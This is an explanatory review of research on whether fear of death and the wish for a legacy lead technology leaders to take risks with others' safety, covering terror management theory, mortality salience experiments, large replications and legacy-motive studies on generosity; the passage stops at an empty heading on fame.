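# Fear of death, desire for legacy, and the risks technology leaders take

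## What are existential motives, and how could they affect a decision about technology?

Existential motives come from knowing that one will die. They include fear of death and the wish for something of oneself to last, whether a body, a company or a name. Some leaders of powerful technology companies say openly that they want to defeat death or leave a mark on history, and critics argue that such wishes lead them to take risks with everyone else's safety. The question is whether a leader's wish not to die, or not to be forgotten, changes what the leader is willing to risk.

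An existential motive differs from an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A founder who pays for a hospital wing named after her has an existential motive but endangers nobody, while a company could endanger all of humanity only to increase next year's profits.

### Fear of death and the wish to last

Death anxiety is fear or distress about one's own death, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. The cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker made some of the boldest claims for its importance in *The Denial of Death* (1973), where he called the fear of death "a mainspring of human activity". He argued that humans share the instinct of self-preservation with other animals but also know that they will die. In his view, nobody could function while always aware of this, so people repress the knowledge, and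 they keep it repressed by earning a feeling of lasting worth. Becker saw every society as a "hero system", a set of roles in which a person can earn that feeling. Some people build a cathedral or a skyscraper, others raise a family, and they hope that what they made will outlast them.

Whether everyone fears death is an old dispute, and Becker describes the opposing view. Children have no idea of death until the age of about three to five, and may not grasp that it comes to everyone until nine or ten. Some psychiatrists concluded that a child with a warm and dependable mother grows up able to accept death, and that morbid fear of it comes from bad experience. Becker replied that the fear only looks absent because people repress it. He recognized that this reply was weak, since a theorist who attributes every missing sign to repression "can't lose", and he pointed to tests of skin response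 as a way to detect fear that people do not admit. Hager (2023), in *Capital as Death Denial*, keeps the assumption that fear of death shapes all societies but warns against assuming that people in the past shared a modern attitude to death. The dispute matters less for a question about particular leaders, because a fear that everyone had in equal measure could not explain why one executive gambles and another holds back. The strength of the fear, or the outlet a person finds for it, would have to differ.

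Academics at first mostly dismissed Becker's work as untestable or wildly speculative. In *Tales from the Crypt* (1998), Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski describe how they found his books in 1980 and used them to develop terror management theory. According to the theory, people hold off fear of death by defending their worldview and their self-esteem. They argue that a culture offers its members either literal or symbolic immortality. In the psychology of religion, literal immortality usually means an afterlife; the thesis *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality* defines it as conscious life after death. Technologists use the term in a more physical sense, to mean continuing to live by means of medicine, preservation of the body or mind uploading (copying the structure and working of a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, runs there). Symbolic immortality means living on through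 works, children, institutions or reputation.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1970) distinguished five modes in which people gain a sense of immortality. They may feel that they live on biologically, through their descendants; theologically, through an afterlife or another spiritual victory over death; creatively, through lasting works and influence; through nature, which goes on without them; or in experiences so intense that time and death seem to vanish. The theological mode overlaps with what terror management theorists call literal immortality. Lifton thought that history had moved, on the whole, from literal promises of eternal life towards symbolic ones, and he saw cryonics, the freezing of bodies at death in the hope of later revival, as a return to the most literal kind of quest. Becker saw denial in the sense of immortality, but Lifton saw something healthier, and Kearl's encyclopedia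 entry *Immortality, Symbolic* quotes his later view that it may be the most authentic alternative to denying death.

For someone who builds technology, the creative mode is the obvious one, and it brings in the legacy motive, the wish to leave something that lasts and to get credit for it. *The Legacy Motive* (Fox, Tost and Wade-Benzoni, 2010) defines a legacy as an enduring meaning attached to a person's identity and shown in their effect on others after death. An anonymous software patch that keeps power stations safe for fifty years has a lasting effect, but it might not satisfy an engineer who wants a legacy, because nobody would know who wrote it. *From Telling a Life Story to Creating One* (Goya-Tocchetto, Paek and Wade-Benzoni, 2026) notes earlier findings that circumstances can activate the motive, so it need not be a fixed trait. *The Legacy Motive* counts reminders of death among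 those circumstances. Psychologists call the state that such a reminder produces mortality salience.

### One decision, many motives

These motives are hard to tell from ordinary ones because both often lead to the same acts. For example, a hypothetical 61-year-old executive runs a company that has engineered a virus to carry a gene into human cells and slow their ageing. Her safety staff find signs that the virus can spread from person to person, and they ask for eighteen more months of tests in sealed laboratories. She refuses and starts trials on volunteers who go home every night.

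Money would explain her decision, since her share options lapse next year. So would competition from a rival firm that is a few months behind, or curiosity, since she has worked on the problem for thirty years and wants to see whether the treatment works. She may be thinking of the patients who will die while the tests run, or she may believe that no official should stand between an adult and a medicine. Fear of death may also influence her, because she is 61, her father died at 66, and she intends to take the treatment herself. So may the desire for a legacy, since she would like medical students to learn her name.

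The decision alone isn't enough to tell which of these motives was behind it, but they would lead to different choices if the circumstances changed. If the rival went bankrupt, an executive who cared only about winning could wait. If the treatment turned out to work only in people under forty, an executive over forty who wanted it for herself would lose her reason to hurry, but one who wanted a legacy would not. If another firm offered to run the trial sooner but take all the credit, an altruist would accept, while an executive who wanted a legacy would be reluctant. Real cases seldom include such clear changes, but they are useful evidence of motive when they do.

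Ordinary motives can create a good deal of danger without any fear of death. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race to build AI had neither their lifespan nor their place in history at stake. They still often chose unsafe development, even in the version with the highest private risk, because it was faster and paid better. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), likewise attribute the pressure towards dangerous AI to commercial competition, profit and national security.

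Becker would have resisted this sorting. He thought that people accumulate money partly to assure themselves of their own heroic worth, and Solomon and colleagues count a great fortune among the things that let a person live on symbolically. On that view, greed is itself a form of the fear of death, and rivalry and ideology may be too. But if the same motive lies behind every act, it can't be used to predict which act a person will choose. Becker himself wrote that fear of death "is not the only motive of life", and he thought the wish to defeat evil for the sake of unborn generations was just as vital. The narrower claim worth testing is that a leader with a strong existential motive makes different decisions than the same leader would make without it.

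### From the motive to the harm

That claim is true of a real disaster only if five conditions are met. The leader must have the motive, and the motive must change the leader's preferences about either risk (how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable) or time (how soon the result has to come). The leader must have enough freedom to act on the changed preference, and must as a result make a decision that would otherwise have gone another way. Finally, the harm must fall on other people.

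An existential motive doesn't necessarily change a person's preferences, though critics can easily assume it does. Someone can dread death every night and still run a company exactly as a calmer person would. When preferences do change, impatience may matter more than a taste for risk. The invented executive may dislike risk as much as her safety staff do but be unwilling to wait until she is nearly 63.

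Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, define managerial discretion as the latitude of action available to a manager. Following an older model by Hambrick and Finkelstein, they trace it to the industry, the organisation and the person. Managers have more discretion in growing markets with volatile demand and in firms with spare cash. Heavy regulation, powerful buyers or suppliers, and a firm's size, age and settled routines reduce it. Discretion also depends partly on the manager's beliefs. Miller, Kets de Vries and Toulouse found in 1982 that chief executives who believed they controlled events innovated more and took greater risks. A leader's private fear therefore has the most room to affect decisions in a young, rich, lightly regulated company under a dominant founder, and would probably have little effect in a regulated water utility. This is one reason why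 it matters who controls the AI companies.

Fox and colleagues describe a class of decisions in which the people who decide hold all the power and have died, retired or otherwise left before the consequences arrive. People discount harm that is distant in time, and discount it further when it falls on strangers, so these decisions invite carelessness. The description fits leaders who seek a legacy better than those who seek literal immortality, because someone who expects to live another three hundred years also expects to be around for the consequences. It also doesn't fit a fast, global catastrophe, in which the leader dies with everyone else. Bystanders are still worse off than the leader, because they had no say in the gamble and would get none of the glory if it succeeded.

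### Calculation, defence and reputation

A motive could change a preference in at least three ways, the simplest of which is calculation. A leader reasons that the technology could lengthen her life if it arrives before she dies, and that having it sooner is worth some danger. She can reason this way without feeling any dread. A patient who agrees to a risky operation reasons in much the same way, but the leader's decision also puts other people at risk.

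The same reasoning can also lead to caution. The writer Alan Harrington wanted science to abolish death and expected the fear of it to disappear as well. Becker, drawing on the scholar Jacques Choron, replied that very long-lived people would be more afraid, because a virus or an accident could take 900 years of life from them instead of 90. Harrington seems to have partly expected this, since he imagined his immortals kneeling before something like a giant slot machine and worshipping luck. Becker's reply applies to people who already have the long life or feel sure of getting it. A man of 75 who expects to miss it by a decade has much less to lose by haste, so two leaders with the same wish might make opposite choices because of their ages.

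A bold act raises a leader's self-esteem, which reduces the fear of death, and this psychological defence requires no calculation. Solomon and colleagues trace it to childhood, when parents reward good behaviour with affection and the child comes to link being good with being safe. Later, the culture's standards replace the parents', and those standards vary. Solomon and colleagues note that medieval Christians counted excessive profit as the sin of avarice, while in modern America wealth is a central source of self-esteem. By this reasoning, fear of death will make a founder daring among people who admire daring, but careful among aircraft inspectors. Becker thought that societies which blamed early deaths on spirits and broken taboos had become compulsively careful. The experimental results are also mixed. Simply Psychology's *Terror Management Theory* describes an experiment in which a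 film about road accidents lowered drivers' stated intention to drive recklessly but raised their actual speed, and a large replication of the classic effect that found almost nothing.

Concern for reputation can also encourage or discourage risk. A leader who believes that posterity remembers only great deeds may see a modest, careful success as a wasted life. Terrible deeds can be remembered too. Kearl treats infamy as a dark form of symbolic immortality and cites the Columbine school killers, one of whom predicted that film directors would fight over the story. But a leader who cares how people will remember her also has good reason to fear being blamed for a disaster. Fox and colleagues suggest that fear of a bad legacy may move people more than hope of a good one, because bad events hold attention for longer. They also warn that a person building a legacy acts on their own view of future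 people's interests, which may not benefit society.

The risk of extinction should deter leaders who want a legacy more than anyone else. Lifton thought that nuclear weapons had undermined the existing modes of immortality. A large enough war might leave no descendants, readers or institutions to carry on anyone's name. But this risk would do little to deter a leader who puts the chance of extinction near zero, or who believes that machines would remember her just as well.

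### What would count as evidence

Each route can lead to boldness or caution, so we can infer very little about a leader's decisions from the motive alone. Some kinds of evidence are more informative than others.

A public statement is the weakest kind of evidence about a motive. A founder who tells an interviewer that death is a problem to solve may mean it, or may be trying to recruit biologists and attract investors. People are also bad at identifying their own reasons. Fox and colleagues draw on research in which people first lean towards whatever suits them and then look for a justification. An executive who says she acts purely for humanity therefore deserves as much doubt as one who boasts of wanting to live for ever.

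Spending a lot of money is better evidence of a motive than talk. Someone who puts a large part of her fortune into research on ageing probably does want to live longer. A billionaire who signs up for cryonic preservation shows little more than she would by talking about it, because the fee is trivial to her. Even a real sacrifice, though, doesn't show how she runs the company.

Private documents can close some of that gap. If the invented executive had written to a friend on the night before the trials that she was 61 and could not wait for the tests, the letter would link her motive to the decision. People writing privately have less reason to perform, but they can still deceive themselves. Executives who expect lawsuits also learn to watch what they write, so the absence of such a letter would prove little.

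The strongest evidence is a comparison with leaders who lack the motive but are otherwise similar, such as executives of about her age who face the same rivals and have received the same warning from their safety staff. If they press ahead too, her fear of death probably made little difference, even if it was sincere. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because researchers can't randomly assign a fear of death to executives, and people who seek immortality may have liked risk to begin with. Anyone who agrees with Becker that the fear is universal and mostly hidden will also doubt that the comparison group is free of it.

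## Do reminders of death make people take more risks?

Since the late 1980s, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which they remind some volunteers that they will die and compare them with others. The volunteers stand in for executives, who cannot be randomly assigned a fear of death. In some experiments, the reminded group drove faster, gambled less wisely or said they would be more willing to try drugs, though often only certain participants showed the effect. In others, the reminder made people more careful with money. Larger and stricter experiments published since 2019 have mostly failed to reproduce the best-known effect of these reminders, so the findings on risk now look much less secure.

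### The standard experiment

Terror management theory proposes that people's worldview and self-esteem hold off the fear of death. If so, a reminder of death should make people defend their culture's values more fiercely or work harder to feel good about themselves. Psychologists call this prediction the mortality salience hypothesis. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues first tested it in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (1989). In their first experiment, judges who were reminded of their own death recommended harsher bail terms for a prostitute than judges who were not.

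Most later experiments start with a writing task. Half of the participants, chosen at random, describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", and then what they think will happen to them as they die and afterwards. The other half answer the same questions about dental pain. Comparing the two groups should separate the effect of thinking about death from the effect of thinking about something unpleasant. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports that about 80% of the experiments in a large 2010 review used writing questions like these.

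Participants then spend a few minutes on something else, such as a crossword or a 20-question mood survey. *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety* (Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and Kesebir, 2013) explains why the theory calls for this delay. While people are consciously thinking about death, they respond to it directly, for example by resolving to exercise or see a doctor more often. Symbolic defences, such as patriotism and the pursuit of self-esteem, should emerge only after people stop consciously thinking about death.

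Researchers measure the effect last. In the classic version, American participants read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it, then rate both authors. If the group reminded of death favours the patriotic author more than the control group does, researchers count the difference as worldview defence. Researchers who study risk replace the essays with a driving simulator, a gamble or a list of dangerous activities.

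The theory predicts that after a reminder of death, a risk will appeal to people only if taking it would make them feel more valuable, so researchers have mostly looked for the effect in particular groups.

### Driving, drugs and gambling

*The impact of mortality salience on reckless driving* (1999) reports four experiments by Taubman Ben-Ari and colleagues, with 603 participants in all. The researchers first asked how much driving mattered to each person's self-esteem. After reminding half of the participants of death, they measured either how recklessly people said they would drive or how fast they drove in a simulator. The reminder led to riskier driving only among people whose self-esteem depended on driving. In the fourth experiment, some participants were also told that they drove well, and this praise removed the effect. The theory predicts this, because a driver who speeds to feel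 worthwhile has less need to speed after a compliment.

A later experiment, *Reckless driving and gender*, tested 206 young men and women and found that a reminder of death made only the men who cared about their driving say they were more willing to drive recklessly. Hirschberger, Florian and colleagues (2002), in *Gender Differences in the Willingness to Engage in Risky Behavior*, also found an effect in men but not in women. They asked 101 American college students how willing they were to take various risks, and 106 Israeli high-school students whether they would take drugs that someone offered them in three imaginary situations. Among the Israeli students, the effect of the reminder also depended on self-esteem, but only when a friend offered the drugs.

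Nearly all of these participants were predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions can mislead. Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer's *Does a threat appeal moderate reckless driving?* reports the road-accident film experiments, in which people's stated intentions and actual driving moved in opposite directions. The two experiments had only 109 participants in total, so the contrast may be a fluke. If it is real, questionnaire answers can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. Lam, Morrison and Smeesters (2009), in *Gender, intimacy, and risky sex*, avoided this problem by offering participants a free gift at the end of an experiment. After a reminder of death, men were less likely than women to choose a packet of condoms over a pen.

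Other researchers expected the effect to depend on a person's general level of self-esteem. *He Shoots He Scores* (Aldeborgh, 2012) describes a 2006 experiment by Mark Landau and Jeff Greenberg in which students imagined telling a joke in a graduation speech. One joke would be extremely funny if it worked but might fall flat, while the other would reliably get a modest laugh. Students chose between them ten times, and the riskier joke became less likely to work each time. Among students with high self-esteem, those who had thought about death chose the riskier joke more often than those who hadn't. Landau and Greenberg argued that people with high self-esteem can withstand a failure and so try to add to their self-esteem, while people with low self-esteem protect what they have.

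Aldeborgh tried to extend this finding to sport, with 105 students who could shoot a basketball from lines worth one, three or five points. Aldeborgh predicted that students with high self-esteem would take the hardest shot most often if they had thought about death and believed they were competing, but the results didn't confirm this. Some significant patterns appeared when Aldeborgh replaced self-esteem with the students' own ratings of their athletic ability. *Scuba Diving Risk Taking* contradicts Landau and Greenberg more directly. Among 124 divers, the reminder of death increased willingness to take risks underwater only in those who had low self-esteem and little confidence in their diving.

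*Going for broke* (Hart, Schwabach and Solomon, 2010) used the Iowa gambling task, in which players repeatedly draw cards from four decks to win or lose money. Two of the decks pay larger prizes but also carry losses so large that players who keep choosing them end up worse off, and players have to discover this for themselves. Participants who had thought about death made riskier choices and did worse. *Going all in* (Schwabach, 2009), an undergraduate thesis that Hart supervised, reports the same result on the same task, whether participants had high or low self-esteem. The two reports may well describe the same people, so they hardly count as independent confirmation. Poor scores also don't necessarily show a greater willingness to take risks, because people still thinking about death might just be slower to notice which decks lose money.

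Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that thoughts of death encourage some people to take risks, but the results differ on which people. The effect appeared among people who cared about the activity in one experiment, men in another, confident people in a third and unconfident people in a fourth. In the card game, self-esteem made no difference. The theory can explain each result after the fact, but a researcher who can divide participants by sex, self-esteem, skill or interest has many chances to find an effect in one subgroup by luck. Most of this work also predates the widespread use of preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data.

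### Saving money and waiting for it

Zaleskiewicz and colleagues expected reminders of death to make people save more, because savings give people a sense of control over the future. They asked 88 Polish adults to divide an imaginary windfall of 10,000 złoty (about $3,330) between saving and spending. Those who had first answered questions about death saved 6,386 złoty on average, compared with 4,818 for those who had answered questions about dental pain. In a similar experiment with 81 Americans and an imaginary $10,000, people reminded of death saved an average of $7,622, compared with $6,635 in the comparison group.

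Another of their experiments tested the reverse, whether thinking about money affects fear of death. They asked 120 Polish adults to imagine good weather, spending a windfall on luxuries, or saving it, and then gave them a 12-item questionnaire about fear of death. The average score was 7.1 for those who imagined good weather, 5.8 for those who imagined spending and 4.6 for those who imagined saving. So a cautious act may ease the fear of death at least as well as an extravagant one. Yet Zaleskiewicz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which reminders of death made people want luxury cars and watches, expect to spend more on pleasure, and behave more greedily in a game about managing a forest.

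*Let Us Eat and Drink, for Tomorrow We Shall Die* (Ferraro, Shiv and Bettman, 2005) offers a way to reconcile such results by proposing that people have limited self-control and, after a reminder of death, devote more of it to whatever matters to their self-esteem. The reminder should therefore make people eat more carefully if they take pride in eating well, and indulge if they don't.

Reminders of death might also change how patient people are, which psychologists measure with choices such as £20 now or £100 in six months. Kelley and Schmeichel reported that people who wrote about their own death were more willing to wait for the larger sum. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* (Tunney and Raybould, 2022) repeated the experiment online with the same questions and a preregistered plan. It analysed answers from 189 people, and about 160 should have been enough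 to detect an effect as large as the original. People who thought about death were slightly less patient, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second, standard measure of patience also showed no effect.

Tunney and Raybould add that researchers could have explained either outcome. Thoughts of death might make people impatient because they may not live to collect the larger reward, or patient because they have come to value the future.

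### The large replications

For years, the basic effect seemed beyond doubt in the wider literature. Burke and colleagues combined hundreds of experiments in 2010, and Sætrevik and Sjåstad give their pooled effect as d = 0.82. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, so this was an unusually large effect for a writing task that takes a few minutes.

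The pooled average may be too high because of publication bias. The experiments were small, some with as few as 17 participants, and a small experiment can reach statistical significance only if its estimate of the effect happens to be large. If researchers publish those results and not the others, the published average will overstate the effect, and combining more published studies won't correct it. The best check is a large new experiment whose results will be published whatever they are.

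In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 21 American laboratories with about 2,200 participants repeated a well-known 1994 experiment that used the patriotic and critical essays.

Klein and colleagues wanted to know whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, so some laboratories followed a procedure that experts in the theory had helped design, while the others devised their own from the published article. Neither version produced the effect, which left the question unanswered. In the final report in 2022, the overall effect was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

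Accounts of the project give the number of laboratories as either 21 or 17. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues explain in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* that all 21 collected data, but the main analysis in the final report excluded those with 60 or fewer participants, leaving 17. The analysis also excluded the 566 people who had taken part before the team preregistered its plan. After some further exclusions, 1,544 participants remained.

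Supporters of the theory objected to these choices. Pyszczynski, who helped create the theory, argued with Chatard and Hirschberger in 2020 that the preregistered plan required at least 40 people in each group. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect in the expected direction. Their key analyses used seven laboratories, all of which had followed the expert-advised procedure. They narrowed the sample further on theoretical grounds, since an essay that criticises the United States should threaten only people who identify with the country.

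Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of exclusion rules, including those used by each side. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they included all the laboratories and nearly all the participants, the data were about ten times as likely if the reminder had no effect anywhere as if it had the same positive effect everywhere. Of the 45 analyses, 43 favoured no effect, and the other two favoured an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. Chatard and colleagues' strictest rules left only 225 people, too few to settle the question. The objection therefore doesn't establish an effect among patriotic Americans under expert supervision, though one remains possible.

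The theory's supporters could also object to the timing of *Many Labs 4*. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in a shorter article with the same title, mention that one of the original researchers would not have run the experiment between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. Attitudes to patriotic essays may well have been unusual in those months. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no effect at other times either. They tested 101 Norwegian students in 2015 and 784 Americans online in July 2019, with the usual writing task, delay and essays. The Americans who wrote about death preferred the patriotic essay by 1.15 points, compared with 1.17 in the control group. The researchers also expected thoughts of death to make people share more of an imaginary lottery prize with friends and charities, but the Americans who had written about death gave slightly less.

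One large replication did succeed, but it tested a more modest claim. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing about death makes death-related words come to mind more easily. According to the abstract, the study had 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Some participants completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Six of the 25 fragments had a possible death-related answer. People who had written about death gave an average of 0.17 more of these answers than people who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people.

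Rife and colleagues also found that thoughts of death were most accessible straight away and less so after a delay. Supporters of the theory had argued that people first suppress these thoughts, which then return once they are distracted. This was a main reason for putting a crossword or questionnaire in the middle of the experiment. Rife and colleagues did not test whether thoughts of death change people's values or appetite for risk. All the participants were students, and the data came from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when they may already have been thinking about death.

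### Reading 800 studies at once

In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) re-examined the published literature, which by then included between 643 and 825 relevant studies, depending on how they were counted. They applied several statistical methods for correcting publication bias, which gave differing results. They concluded that at least some of the studies had detected real effects, but that many individual findings were probably spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of r = .18 between the reminder and the response, which corresponds to a d of about 0.37, less than half the 2010 estimate. An effect of that size would account for about 3% of the variation in people's responses.

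Most of the experiments were far too small to detect such an effect reliably. The average study had about 28 people per group, and if the true effect were r = .18, a study of that size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues recommended using 200 people per group and closely following expert advice on procedure.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack drew a harsher conclusion from the same data in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*. He used z-curve, a method for estimating how many weaker results went unpublished from the distribution of strengths among the published significant ones. He then estimated the discovery rate, which is the share of all tests researchers ran, published or not, that came out significant. If no effect existed, chance alone would give a rate of 5%. Schimmack's estimate was 11%, with a confidence interval from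 5% to 21%.

A simple formula turns the discovery rate, D, into the largest share of the significant results that could be false:

maximum false share = (1/D − 1) × (0.05/0.95)

With D at 0.11, the answer is about 43%, but it ranges from 20% at the top of the interval to 100% at the bottom. Schimmack therefore could not rule out that all the significant findings were false, though he did not show that they were. Another method gave him more reason for doubt. Larger studies tend to find smaller effects, and when Chen and colleagues extended this trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error, the effect fell to about zero or slightly below.

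Chen and colleagues think the literature mixes good experiments with bad ones, so an overall average hides some real effects. Schimmack replied that a model in which every study has the same low chance of success fits the data about as well. If that model is right, he pointed out, the effect is real everywhere but so small that even a study with 400 participants would usually miss it. The model's fit weakens the case for a hidden group of strong experiments but doesn't prove that none exist. Schimmack himself made an exception for 15 studies with results too extreme for chance to explain. Such results could reflect real effects, errors in calculation or fraud.

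Even researchers close to the theory now ask for better evidence. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people reminded of death follow whatever social norm they have just been thinking about. If they do, that could explain why reminders seem to produce boldness in one setting and thrift in another. Schindler and colleagues, including Brian Burke, who led the 2010 review, concluded that the idea still needs large, preregistered experiments and a more specific theory of when the effect should occur.

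None of the large replications measured risk-taking, so they don't directly refute the experiments on driving or gambling. But those experiments used the same kind of reminder, and several had samples of only about 100 people, whom the researchers then divided by sex or self-esteem. If the reminder has little or no effect on patriotism, the outcome researchers have studied most, there is less reason to trust a stronger effect on risk in a subgroup of a small sample.

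### From a short prompt to a lifelong preoccupation

Rife and colleagues suggest that even if the theory is right, the usual prompts, such as writing about death for a few minutes, may bring death to mind too weakly to change behaviour. In that case, the failed replications reveal little about people with a strong and lasting fear, such as a founder who has worried about death for thirty years. But the same argument undermines the successful experiments, because most of them used the same prompts. Critics can't cite the driving studies as evidence about founders and also dismiss the replications because a few minutes of writing is too weak a prompt.

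The theory gives no particular reason to expect reckless decisions at work from founders who talk openly about death. It predicts that conscious thoughts of death lead to practical steps such as exercise and medical checks, and that symbolic defences appear when those thoughts have slipped out of focus. A founder who discusses mortality in interviews and pays for research on ageing is thinking about death consciously, so the theory predicts that they will look after their health. Unconscious bravado might be more likely in someone who never mentions death, but that would be very hard to check.

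In the driving experiments, telling people that they drove well removed the effect of the reminder. If that finding is sound, successful founders, who hear a great deal of praise, may have less need to prove themselves through risk. A founder whose reputation has just collapsed might have more. People who start companies may also not respond to thoughts of death by taking more risks. In *Terror Management Theory and Entrepreneurship*, Kinnamon (2014) used the theory to predict that entrepreneurs would react to the prospect of their firm's failure much as people react to the prospect of death, and would become more averse to risk.

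The risks in these experiments also differ from the ones that worry critics of technology companies. Participants chose between jokes, drew cards or imagined taking drugs, and any danger was mostly to themselves. Reckless driving can kill other people on a real road, but not in a simulator. No experiment offered participants a chance to gain extra years of life by endangering strangers.

*Death Anxiety and Risk-Taking for Decisions Affecting the Self and Others*, an undergraduate thesis by Martinez Mejia, comes closer to that choice. It measured people's existing death anxiety instead of trying to create it with a prompt, and asked them to decide about a risky operation that might extend a life. People with more death anxiety were less likely to choose the operation for themselves but more likely to choose it for a family member. This is a correlation from a student project, and the relative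 would receive the operation's benefit as well as its danger, unlike bystanders to a dangerous technology. Still, the result suggests that a lasting fear of death could make people cautious with their own lives and bolder with someone else's. Experiments on driving and gambling would miss this difference.

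## Does the wish to be remembered make people careful or bold?

Psychologists have mostly studied the legacy motive as a source of generosity towards people not yet born. In several experiments, people who had just thought about their legacy gave more to charities with long-term aims, though the effects were modest and the strictest replication found no clear increase in donations. Other experiments link thoughts of death to a desire for fame. People can become famous without protecting anything, so those who want fame and those who want to protect something may make opposite choices about risk.

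### Gifts to later generations

Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012), in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, predicted that thoughts of death would reverse the usual tendency to give less to strangers in the distant future, because a gift that helps people later lets the giver have an effect after death. In the first of their two experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future*, 54 students read a news story about either a fatal aircraft accident or a Russian mathematician. They then decided how much of a $1,000 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Some could give to a charity that met immediate needs, others to one that made lasting improvements. Students who had read about the accident offered an average of $236 to the charity that made lasting improvements and $40 to the other. Those who had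 read about the mathematician gave more to the charity that met immediate needs.

In the second experiment, 71 people imagined being vice-president of an energy company that had discovered an efficient new source of energy. Those who had read about the accident shared more of it with other branches of the company and favoured future recipients over present ones.

With 54 students in four groups, each average comes from only 13 or 14 people, so a few generous students could have produced the gap. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and failures to reproduce other effects of death reminders add to the doubt.

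Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, surveyed 245 Americans about how much they cared about their legacy and let them donate part of a possible $10 bonus to a charity that plants trees. The quarter who cared most gave an average of $3.41, and the quarter who cared least gave $1.75. In an experiment with 312 other people, some wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, and the rest wrote nothing. The essay writers gave an average of $3.34, and the others gave $2.31 (d = 0.34). The writers were told to think of ways they would have a positive impact, such as skills they would teach, so the essay may have encouraged kindness as much as concern for reputation.

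Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action* (Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 988 Americans aged 18 to 87, some of whom wrote about their legacy and others about how to make scrambled eggs. The legacy essay increased donations and intentions to help the environment about equally at all ages. An essay about how climate change might damage a place the writer loved worked just as well. The legacy essay did not make death-related words come to mind more easily, which suggests that the wish for a legacy can influence people who aren't thinking about death.

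*Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered test by a team that included Ezra Markowitz, one of the original researchers. The team compared 527 people who did the legacy exercise with 552 who described their daily routine. The exercise slightly increased intentions to help the environment (d = 0.18), but average donations rose by only 26 cents, from $3.31, which was not statistically significant. Another group wrote to a person who would be 28 in 2050, explaining what they could do now to give that person a sustainable future. These letters raised donations by 49 cents and had a much larger effect on intentions (d = 0.54). *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compares 17 ways of encouraging climate action, also found a letter to a future generation broadly effective. A letter draws attention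 to the person who will live with the results, so concern for that person may matter more than concern for being remembered.

Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025), in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*, studied how people divide their wealth between family and wider causes. The effect is named after the steel magnate, who gave away more than 90% of his fortune. The British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* (2024) describes the four studies. In the first, 1,524 parents divided an imaginary $100,000 among their children's inheritance, their grandchildren's education, cancer research and scholarships. Parents who had written about their lasting impact on future generations gave more to research and scholarships than the other groups did. In the third study, which had 486 participants, 23% of those who had written about their legacy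 pledged money to a charity, compared with 15% of the control group. In the fourth, people chose between giving a real $1 bonus to charity and keeping it for their children, and those who had done the legacy exercise were again more likely to choose charity.

Paek and colleagues replicated their main result themselves in a second study, which is weaker support than a replication by another team. Goya-Tocchetto told the University at Buffalo (2023) that the effect on individual giving was small to medium. In *Reflecting on your legacy could make you more philanthropic, new research finds* (2024), Paek warned that the effect might not last long and noted that most of the 3,656 participants were white Americans. As the British Psychological Society points out, very rich people may behave differently. Sex might matter too. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in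 the present* (2024) reports a study in which thinking about future generations made women more willing to make sacrifices for those generations, but not men, who run most large technology companies.

### Preventing a shared disaster

Most of these experiments measured only gifts, and a generous person isn't necessarily careful. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020) addressed risk more directly in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. They divided 180 people into groups of six and gave each player $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared climate account. A group that paid in at least $120 prevented "dangerous climate change". If a group fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing a further $45 that the researchers had set aside.

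When players expected to receive the $45 in cash the next day, nine of the ten groups reached the target. When the researchers promised to spend the $45 on planting trees for future generations instead, only two of ten groups did. Another ten groups also played for trees but read messages during the game about death, the powerlessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. Seven of these groups reached the target.

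This is the best experimental evidence that a legacy motive can make people work to prevent a catastrophe, but moral persuasion alone could explain the result. All three messages also warned of climate disaster and urged readers to prevent it, while the comparison groups read nothing. Groups contributed an average of $32.00 after the message about death and $39.20 after the one about wartime sacrifice, compared with a baseline of $23.16, so gratitude may have helped at least as much as the thought of dying.

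### Fame and originality

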